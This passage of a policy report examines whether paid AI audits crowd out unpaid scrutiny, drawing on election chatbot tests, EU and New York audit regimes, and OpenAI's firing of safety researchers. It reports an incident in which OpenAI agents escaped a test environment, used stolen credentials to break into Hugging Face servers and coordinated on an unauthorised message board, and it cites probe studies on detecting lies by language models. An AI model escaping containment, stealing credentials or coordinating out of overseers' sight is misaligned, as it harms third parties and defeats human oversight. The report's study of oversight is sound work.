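One of the largest unpaid tests of 2026 concerned the US midterm elections. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, paid the firm Dewey Digital to put common voter questions to seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google Search. Gardner (2026) reported the results up to late October in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The test counts as unpaid scrutiny here because no developer is known to have paid the nonprofit or the firm.

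The testers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked about every candidate in 63 close races. They collected 151,872 answers and about 1.6 million citations. In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all types of questions, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error.

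Results varied more by product than by question. Claude was wrong or outdated on one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Gardner's release does not give the size of the October sample, so the figures for individual products may be based on far fewer answers than the headline total suggests.

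NPR reported the companies' replies in November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface it sells to programmers. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results on the web version. Anthropic's objection identifies a real weakness in automated testing, since a researcher who wants 150,000 answers will naturally use the developer interface, which most voters never use. The comparable web results weaken the objection considerably in this case. An auditor with access to internal records could presumably settle the matter by checking which safeguards were running.

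Anthropic has published its own accounts of the election, using evidence no outsider could collect. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), the company analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that only about 0.01% of US conversations involved someone asking whom or what to vote for. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources and that misuse was rare. This doesn't contradict the nonprofit's findings, because a chatbot can point people to a reliable source and still get the deadline wrong. The nonprofit also asked seven rival products the same questions, a comparison that a developer can't make by reviewing only its own users.

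#### Other election tests

Several other organisations tested chatbots on elections or political claims in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a study by Forum AI in May. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found in August that chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. Two civil-society groups, ISD and States United, examined answers to voters' questions in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) and *AI and Elections* respectively. Schaul and Duncan's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Washington Post, 2026) used addresses in every US county and found that some guides included races that did not exist. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* offers a comparison from 2024, when a panel of testers rated the answers by hand.

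| Tester | Date | Size of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof News | 2024 | 130 answers | About half inaccurate |
| Forum AI | May 2026 | Four chatbots, over 3,100 questions on news topics | Nearly 36% of election answers had a factual error |
| Washington Post | October 2026 | Six chatbots, over 3,000 voter guides | Failed to give the congressional district 48% of the time |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | Seven products, 151,872 answers | 13.9% of sampled answers on how to vote wrong or outdated |

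The error rates don't form a trend, because each tester asked different questions and judged the answers differently. Forum AI's study might also not count as unpaid if a developer pays the company, which is unclear. Even so, reporters and civil-society groups were evidently still testing frontier developers' products as of autumn 2026.

They also had little reason to, because OpenAI's four assessors and Accenture concentrate on alignment and safeguards, not on registration deadlines in Arizona. Paid audits are more likely to have discouraged university groups that test models for deception or hacking skills, if they have discouraged anyone, but no comparable list exists for that work.

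### What outsiders are allowed to use

Anyone can test a public chatbot by hand, but large or repeated tests cost money, and many academics rely on free credits from the companies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compiled the public terms, as of December 2025, of the programmes that a group of African evaluation projects had used.

| Programme | How long access lasts | How a researcher continues |
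|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | One project; length not published | Reapplies, at OpenAI's discretion |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | One project | Reapplies |
| Google research credits | Until the credits expire each cycle | Reapplies in competition with others |
| Microsoft Azure credits | The length of the credit agreement | Reapplies |

None of these companies published rules on what researchers may publish. Free credits did not exempt researchers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies, which forbid some tests. This is one reason researchers want a safe harbour. A researcher who needs more credits next year may also hesitate to embarrass the company that grants them.

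Adan and colleagues examined twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025, chosen from more than 200 candidate sources, and asked who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing, data, money and model access behind it. They rated only two as highly independent. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of high-end computing time that a foundation paid for, and the South African team behind SAfriSenti used university computers and cloud services it bought itself. But both teams trained or adapted their own models, which is much easier to do independently than testing a model that a company controls. Uhura, a set of tests in six African languages, covered models from OpenAI and Anthropic. African researchers designed it, but OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several co-authors. Adan and colleagues rated its independence as partial.

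In the paper's sample, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the resources were never more than partly independent. The paper acknowledges that this is partly true by definition, because it counts the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. For counting evaluators, it is more useful to know that many contributors couldn't carry on alone. In a joint test by government AI institutes in July 2025, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them. Canada, a much richer country, also has no documented role in running models in any of the three joint tests. A count of participants would include both countries, although neither is known to have been able to repeat the tests without the institutes that led them.

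A developer can also end a line of research without changing any rules. If it raises its prices, a grant buys fewer model responses. If it retires a model, outside researchers can't rerun earlier tests on it unless the developer has published the weights and somebody kept a copy. None of the five African benchmarking projects had secured computing for later work, so their testing might have stopped even if the models were still available.

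Account suspensions are the least visible of these obstacles, because only the developers have complete records and a suspended researcher may keep quiet in the hope of getting the account back. At the 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for security researchers, said real examples of research abandoned out of fear would greatly help the case for legal protection, so campaigners presumably had too few.

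OpenAI's public channel for flaw reports and Anthropic's abandoned plan for hidden limits on Claude, both described earlier, have opposite implications for unpaid research. Neither company is known to have acted because of an audit.

### How much outsiders can find without inside access

Goyal and colleagues ran an experiment that helps show where unpaid work is most exposed. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how much of the examined model the probe could see, how many questions it could ask, and how large the probe was. They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

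The fairness task used a probe to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people, a gap that can range from 0 to 1. With reasonably large probes, asking more questions cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An academic able to ask many questions could therefore do nearly as well as an auditor inside the company.

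Access mattered far more when the probe had to detect a developer cheating by reporting the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Goyal and colleagues scored this task on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only final answers, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of questions. Adding access to the raw number behind each answer raised the score by 0.08, and access to the model's internal layers raised it by roughly another 0.11.

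The results for detecting lies by language models fell in between. Probes scored 0.92 with 100 conversations and access to one internal layer. They scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no internal access, so 30 times as much data almost made up for the missing access. Probes that had both reached 0.98. But when the researchers tested the best-equipped probes on kinds of lie the probes had not been trained on, the average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lie, more access made the results worse.

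The fairness and cheating tasks used tiny models with five inputs, and the lie-detection task used four models with public weights, so the numbers won't carry over directly to Claude or ChatGPT. The pattern is still useful, because audits have little unpaid work to displace where research depends on access to a model's internals. Paid audits should therefore displace unpaid work first in subjects such as fairness, if auditors take them up. A fall in unpaid work there would be stronger evidence of displacement than a fall in research that requires such access.

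### Other reasons the numbers could move

If someone compiled yearly counts and found that academic work on frontier developers had dropped, a cut in public research funding could explain the drop equally well. But such a cut would reduce research on every developer, including those without auditors, and would mostly not affect tests run by newspapers. Politics can also discourage research on whole subjects without any budget cut. A developer's employee told Reuel and colleagues that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay", and universities that depend on the same government may well feel similar pressure.

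Computing costs could also reduce unpaid research. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources, and AfroBench, a test in 64 African languages, has a smaller version made so that others could afford to run it. If costs were the cause of a decline, expensive tests, mainly those that need many runs, should become rarer while cheap ones continued. Crowding out would instead reduce research on the subjects that auditors cover, whatever a test costs.

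Automation increases the number of answers collected without increasing scrutiny in proportion. The nonprofit's voting test collected more than a thousand times as many answers as the hand-rated test of 2024. Automated scoring also introduces errors. In the July 2025 joint test, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on which model did the scoring. The number of tests could therefore rise while the number of reliable findings falls.

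Public interest also raises the number of unpaid studies, and it can fade quickly. Outsiders mostly evaluate popular models, as Reuel and colleagues found, and they test for whatever is in the news. About 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the week Anthropic analysed before mid-October, and more than 5% did on Election Day, according to the company's later review. Election tests will almost certainly become rarer in 2027, when the United States has no national election, just as auditors hired under the White House accord start work. Anyone who simply compared 2027 with the year before would wrongly blame the audits for that drop.

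Stricter terms of use are the hardest explanation to separate from crowding out, because research lost to them counts towards the crowd-out rate only if the audits led the developer to tighten the terms. The order of events gives some indication of whether they did. Adan and colleagues recorded terms dating from about nine months before Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, so a researcher could check whether Anthropic's programme has since become less generous than those of developers that have not hired an auditor.

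## What happened where the law required paid audits?

The agreements between AI developers and embedded evaluators are a few months old, but two laws have required companies to buy independent audits since 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to choose staff. Neither law is about frontier developers, but both are useful analogies because academics, journalists and civil-society groups were already studying social media and hiring software when the audits began.

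### Audits and data access under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the DSA requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire and pay an independent auditor every year and publish the audit report. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) sets out the long list of duties that the auditor checks. They range from handling users' complaints to assessing systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, and include any voluntary codes the platform has signed. For each duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative opinion, or gives none if the evidence is insufficient. The platform must give the auditor the necessary data and access to its premises.

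The Act also has rules to protect the auditor's independence. An auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the findings, work for the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or have sold the platform other services in the previous twelve months. But the platform chooses the auditor, as a developer will under Illinois's SB 315.

Article 40 gives outside researchers their own right to platform data. Qualifying researchers may study data that is already public, such as posts and their like counts, without having to collect it by hand. Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted may also request internal data to study systemic risks. The right to public data has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, but researchers could not use the right to internal data until 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect.

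### What the auditors found

According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. EY audited the services of Apple, Meta and Alphabet. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI. The first reports came out in late 2024, and a second round followed a year later. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds, though KPMG has an interest in how the audits look because it carried out some of them.

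| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports compared | 19 | 23 |
| Positive opinions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative opinions | 11% | 6% |

The percentages are shares of the opinions auditors gave on individual duties. They exclude duties on which auditors gave no opinion, including some of the most disputed ones.

Platforms' scores may have improved because they became better at complying, but the results for X suggest that changing auditors may also improve a score. FTI found that X had failed to comply with nine duties, and it criticised how X had assessed the risks from its recommender system, which chooses the posts that users see. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's open investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with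 BDO, and in the second round it received no negative opinion on any individual duty. Changing auditors is legal and X may have had other reasons for it, but any firm considering a harsh opinion now knows that X replaced the auditor that gave one.

Wikipedia is a counterexample. Holistic AI audited it in both rounds. Wikipedia passed on all 77 duties that applied to it in the first round, but had the highest share of negative opinions of any platform in the second. KPMG counted Holistic AI's opinion on each article of the law as an opinion on every duty in that article, which may exaggerate the change. Even so, Holistic AI evidently didn't avoid giving negative opinions to keep a client.

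Some first-round findings depended on inside access. Deloitte applied Zalando's own methods to the retailer's internal data and got different numbers from those in Zalando's transparency report. At Booking.com, Deloitte found errors in the reported number of government orders about unsafe or illegal products. No academic could have checked these figures from outside, so these checks added to total scrutiny without replacing anyone else's work.

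#### What the auditors left out

EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties because the Commission was already investigating them. EY argued that the Commission might hold contrary evidence that EY had not seen (quoted in Holznagel, 2025, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*). KPMG skipped six of TikTok's duties for similar reasons. An industry group to which EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong had recommended this approach. Holznagel finds no legal basis for it, and points out that FTI audited X's risk assessments while the Commission was investigating those assessments.

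In these cases official scrutiny seems to have displaced paid auditing, the reverse of the usual worry. The gap in paid auditing could last for years, since an investigation and any appeals may take that long.

The auditors also did little to test how recommender systems behave. EY expressly gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" in its report on YouTube. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, attribute this to methods that accounting firms developed for financial records. Auditors inspect documents, interview managers and repeat a procedure to confirm that it works. These methods suit a ledger, which behaves consistently, but a recommender system responds to each user and changes constantly.

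Outside researchers usually study recommendation systems by creating accounts and recording what the platform shows them. One study that Solarova and colleagues cite used accounts that had never left a comment. For 34% of the videos it recommended to these accounts, TikTok still gave past comments on similar videos as the reason. An auditor who took TikTok's explanations as evidence of how its system works would have missed this. Because auditors and outside researchers use such different methods, they probably find mostly different problems, and the audits would have had little outside testing to displace.

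### Did auditors and outsiders use each other's work?

The auditors seem to have made little use of outside research. The DSA requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Civil-society groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram users had to keep reselecting this feed. According to Holznagel, EY's audit didn't mention the problem. Scott (2024), in *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*, also found that platforms and auditors had consulted few civil-society groups.

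The Commission's rules would allow a larger role for outside scrutiny. A recital reproduced by the legal database Lexaris describes audits as "one among several sources of information and analysis" for regulators. Auditors must test a platform's algorithms when they have reasonable doubts about its compliance, and Holznagel argues that findings by academics, journalists and whistleblowers should be enough to raise such doubts. If auditors accepted that reading, a good outside study could require a paid auditor to run a test, which would give researchers another reason to do such studies.

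Outsiders have made more use of the audit reports. Zornetta reviewed all 19 from the first round, and Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors had checked the same duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The reports also disclosed some of the platforms' internal rules. Holznagel learned from EY's audit that Facebook considers 72 hours a "timely" response to a complaint. A user who frequently posts clearly illegal material faces a 24-hour block only after seven violations in a year. Critics could use these facts to argue that Facebook's standards are too lax.

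However, much of this outside work examines the auditors more than the platforms, as Bak-Coleman's essays on AI evaluators do.

### Researchers lost access as the audits began

While platforms were preparing for their first audits, outsiders lost two of their best sources of data. One was Twitter's data interface, which let researchers download posts in bulk. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) note in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* that the interface's openness had made Twitter the most studied social media platform. The other was CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that let researchers and journalists track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram.

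| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Twitter announces the end of free access to its data interface; large-scale access soon costs tens of thousands of dollars a month |
| December 2023 | The Commission opens proceedings against X, partly over researchers' access |
| April 2024 | The Commission opens proceedings against Meta, partly over its plan to close CrowdTangle |
| July 2024 | The Commission's preliminary findings say X is breaking the rules on researchers' access |
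| August 2024 | Meta closes CrowdTangle |
| Late 2024 | Platforms publish the first audit reports |
| October 2025 | Preliminary findings say Meta and TikTok are also breaking the access rules; the right to internal data takes effect |
| December 2025 | The Commission fines X €120 million for breaches that include its treatment of researchers |

Paid audits rose from zero in 2022 to 23 in 2025, while researchers lost access to data. The audits are unlikely to have caused the loss at X, which ended free access soon after a change of owner and more than a year and a half before anyone published a DSA audit. X charged businesses as well as academics. The timing is less clear for CrowdTangle, because EY was already auditing Meta when the tool closed. But Meta had stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users in January 2022, before the DSA became law, so the closure looks like the last step in a longer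 withdrawal of access.

The law could also have contributed by defining who must get access, because a company then has less reason to keep a voluntary tool that serves a wider group. Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which is open to academics and nonprofit researchers but not to most newsrooms. If the law influenced Meta this way, the cause was the duty to serve researchers, not the duty to buy audits, and journalists lost more than academics did. I know of no evidence that settles whether the law had this effect.

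Whatever caused the losses, the paid auditors did little to expose them. FTI concluded that X was meeting its duty to give researchers public data, although the Commission had just made a preliminary finding that it was not. The auditors of Facebook and TikTok gave no opinion on some duties, including researchers' access. According to KPMG, auditors in the second round gave no platform a negative opinion on any part of Article 40, and they reached no conclusion on public data for about a quarter of platforms.

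The favourable opinion on X doesn't seem to have reassured the Commission, which fined the company a year later. The Commission could enforce unpaid researchers' rights regardless of what a paid auditor thought. But enforcement was slow. The fine came almost two years after the case against X opened, and it did not revive the research that people had abandoned in the meantime.

It is too early to judge whether the right to internal data works. KPMG found that platforms had set up procedures for such requests but had received none during the second audit period, which ended before the rules took effect. The 2026 audits are the first to cover those rules in operation. A team that won approval early in 2026 might still be collecting or analysing data at the end of the year, so the number of requests that platforms grant, refuse or delay would be a better early measure than the number of published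 studies.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year (Mayuga, 2025). They must also publish information about the audit. Most employers lease these tools from software vendors, so the company that hires the auditor is often the developer's customer.

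The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75. US enforcement agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

Few employers posted audits or notices online. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software. An employer with no audit online may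 not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply or may be ignoring it. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

Several auditors interviewed for a related study said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This can make financial sense for an employer, because the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while an unfavourable audit could help applicants win a much more expensive discrimination case. If many employers hide their audits, even a small loss of outside scrutiny would reduce what the public knows about hiring tools.

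#### Outsiders re-examined the published audits

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, including staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. New York City kept no central collection, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers built a public tracker and saved permanent copies.

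They also found problems that a quick reader would miss. Some auditors had used artificial test data, including scores from a random number generator, which say nothing about how a tool treats real applicants. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If a group has a known applicants, of whom b were selected, and another x applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in the range

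b / (a + x) to (b + x) / (a + x)

If a group has 100 known applicants, 50 of whom were selected, and another 100 applicants have unknown backgrounds, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges throughout their data and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. That figure rests on the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

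Even the published ratios were less reassuring than they first appeared. Wright and colleagues had found nearly all of them above 0.8, but 53% of audits in the larger collection contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Both results can be true because each audit reports many ratios.

Press coverage also became more critical. Gerchick and colleagues quote early stories saying that employers would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", and later ones saying that the law had "largely failed". This change fits the idea that outsiders overestimate a new audit at first and correct the mistake if they can read the results. In New York, they could read only the audits that employers chose to publish.

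#### The state reviews the city's enforcement

The city relied on complaints to find violations, and it received two complaints in two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to complain about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls went to the wrong place.

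The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies that the city had reviewed. They found at least 17 problems, where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a guide from an IT services firm. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI performed about a fifth of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and it would gain business from stricter enforcement.

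Scrutiny by people not paid by employers or vendors continued after the law took effect. Consumer Reports took part in the study by Wright and colleagues, as its *New Research* describes, and the ACLU contributed to the later study. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job seeker sued a large vendor of hiring software in February 2023, and in May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of applicants nationwide. The New York audits, which cover race and sex, evidently didn't stop lawyers from pursuing age discrimination, which auditors had no duty to check.

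But the suit began before the law took effect, and the law may not have contributed to it. The academic studies mostly examined the law and its audits. The researchers rarely had applicants' data, so they couldn't repeat an audit or find out whether an unaudited tool was worse.

### A right to data or a summary to read

| | Digital Services Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who usually pays the auditor? | The platform | The employer or the software vendor |
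| What does the public receive? | An audit report, with confidential parts removed | A summary of selection rates by race and sex |
| What else can researchers demand? | Public data, and internal data after vetting | Nothing |
| Who enforces the law? | Mainly the Commission | A city department that relies on complaints |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | $1,500 per violation per day |

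Under the DSA, a researcher who doubts an auditor's conclusion can ask the platform for data and test it. In New York, the same researcher can only look for inconsistencies in what the auditor published. Gerchick and colleagues did this well, but even they could only calculate how wrong an audit might be. Under the DSA, a company that tries to satisfy the public with a favourable audit must still give outsiders access to data. This right is limited, though, and Hartmann and colleagues want the EU to extend it explicitly to investigative journalists and more civil-society groups.

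Neither case can be used to estimate a crowd-out rate, because neither has a control group to indicate how much outside work there would have been without the audits. For the DSA, such a group might be similar platforms just below the 45-million-user threshold. The DSA also introduced audits, data rights and a powerful regulator together, so any effect of the audits is mixed with the effects of the other two. In New York, so few audits were published that even a large effect per audit would be hard to detect.

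The cases show that compulsory paid audits don't always end unpaid scrutiny, since outsiders kept working under both laws and found faults that the auditors had missed. They also show that a company can cut off unpaid researchers for reasons unrelated to audits, and that a legal right to data gives those researchers some protection. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40. Under that Act, outsiders who need more than the public version of a frontier model depend on access that developers offer voluntarily, as CrowdTangle's users did.

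## Do auditors inside a company replace whistleblowers or help them?

Employees don't need a research programme or a legal right to data to see unreleased models and internal documents, because they already have access through their jobs. A whistleblower and an embedded evaluator may know about the same problem, so paid audits could displace whistleblowing even where they displace little academic work.

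### How an auditor changes an employee's choices

An employee who is worried about a model can tell a manager, who may do nothing, or go outside the company and risk dismissal or a lawsuit. Talking to an auditor is a third option. The developer has already agreed to show the auditor confidential material, so an employee who answers the auditor's questions within that agreement should be safe. The auditor can also check the employee's claim against internal records, which a reporter usually can't do.

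Suppose ten employees each know of a different serious problem. Without an auditor, two of them tell a reporter and eight stay silent. With a paid auditor inside the company, six tell the auditor, including one who would otherwise have told the reporter, and one still tells the reporter. The audit has added six findings and displaced one unpaid disclosure, so the crowd-out rate is about 0.17 and total findings rise from two to seven. But the public still learns of only two problems if the auditor publishes one of its six findings, and of only one if it publishes none.

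The auditor could also make it riskier for employees to tell anyone else. A company that disciplines an employee for talking to an outside researcher can reply that the employee should have gone to the auditor. It may have a legitimate reason to tighten its confidentiality rules, since outsiders on the premises create more ways for secrets to leak. Either way, informal conversations that managers used to tolerate could become grounds for dismissal.

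Employees may also assume that the auditor will find the problem or a colleague will mention it, which is the volunteer's dilemma again. Waiting for someone else to speak is easy if the auditor only reads documents. But if the auditor asks an employee a direct question in an interview, staying silent means concealing something, and fewer people will be comfortable with that.

The company often knows which employees an auditor has interviewed. Apollo, for example, must involve OpenAI before it talks to unapproved employees. For an employee who fears retaliation, an auditor may therefore be a poor substitute for a reporter, who can keep a source's identity from the company.

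### The dismissals at OpenAI

The best-documented dispute over employees' contact with an evaluator began with a security incident. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The agents were looking for information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes how the agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Its contributors were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from Redwood Research.

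Months before the breach, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from House Democrats that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to be done quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter.

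About five weeks after METR's report, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The firings became public on 1 October. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that an investigation had confirmed the three handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

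The researchers gave their side a week later in a four-page letter and social media posts. The table draws on the letter and on Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
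| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | No specific reason made public | He discussed limits on hard-to-monitor models with other companies, told his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason aloud and never put it in writing.

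#### The letter and OpenAI's denial

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They argued that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on the people who remained. If conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get someone fired, they wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They worried that colleagues would stop raising concerns or working closely with outside experts, and that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving evaluators much less access.

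The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to embed outside evaluators, to state clearly how employees may work with safety organisations, and to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models are doing. A September article in The Information had described a supposed new model design that would be harder to monitor. The researchers denied being the article's source and said the leak had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

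OpenAI replied the next day that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune, Forlini's publication, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not give details or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

Later reports offered a possible explanation. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they used disappearing messages when chatting with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. Free Press Journal adds that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room,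 so the company had other reasons to worry about secrecy.

#### What both sides accept

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three researchers and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Nobody seems to dispute that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to deal with METR. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether those rules were clear at the time. OpenAI has not published evidence that would let an outsider decide, though an employer may have good reasons to keep a personnel file private.

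Greenblatt's role makes it harder to separate permitted disclosures from prohibited ones. He was one of the three people investigating OpenAI with its permission, but also an outside researcher with his own interest in the safety of its models. An employee could properly tell him about the Hugging Face agents but break the rules by telling him about an unrelated model design. The phrases "The way he communicated with METR" and "Signal chats with Greenblatt" might refer to the same messages, although no public account confirms this. A developer that hires an auditor will face the same difficulty whenever the auditor's staff have friends or former colleagues inside the company.

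In a letter of 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". They asked OpenAI to promise not to fire staff for sharing safety information, and sent it 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. But the researchers say they were doing their jobs with their managers' knowledge, and in their own letter they don't claim to have exposed any wrongdoing to METR. By their account, the dispute was about authorised contact with an evaluator. That may worry auditors more than a dispute about a leak to a newspaper, because auditors depend on employees who feel free to answer questions.

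On 16 November OpenAI named METR as one of its four embedded assessors, so the worst outcome the researchers feared didn't happen. But the announcement didn't mention the chief executive's stronger pledge of 12 September, and Mowshowitz took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from that pledge.

The firings may have contributed to the narrower terms, but OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to narrow the terms. It was already worried about trade secrets in its talks with evaluators, as was Anthropic, which had not fired these researchers. The new programme's protocols include a section on discussions with employees, so OpenAI has at least written down some of the rules the researchers wanted. Written rules could make staff more willing to talk to evaluators, or less willing if every conversation needs approval.

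### Why one case can't show a trend

OpenAI fired people over alleged leaks before it had embedded evaluators. In April 2024 Woo and Palazzolo reported that it had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #8* that the main official complaint against Aschenbrenner was that he had shared a memo with outside researchers six months earlier. Aschenbrenner said he had removed the confidential parts, and that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028. His case is similar enough to the 2026 dispute to suggest that OpenAI might have fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni even if nobody had proposed embedded evaluation.

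Employees were also complaining about secrecy before the Hugging Face investigation. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported in June 2024 that eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind had signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. A count that began with the investigation would leave out this earlier pressure on staff and could lead readers to attribute all of the pressure to the evaluators.

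Disclosures by AI employees are also too rare for a count over a short period to be informative. If they happen independently and average two a year, about one year in seven will have none even when nothing has changed, so no disclosures in 2027 would be weak evidence of a chilling effect. Many disclosures that year wouldn't rule one out, because a serious accident could give employees more to disclose while making each of them less willing to disclose it.

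Because METR is unpaid, even a proven chilling effect at OpenAI would be weak evidence about the influence of fees. A paid auditor might frighten employees more if they thought it worked for management, or less if its contract specified who could talk to it.

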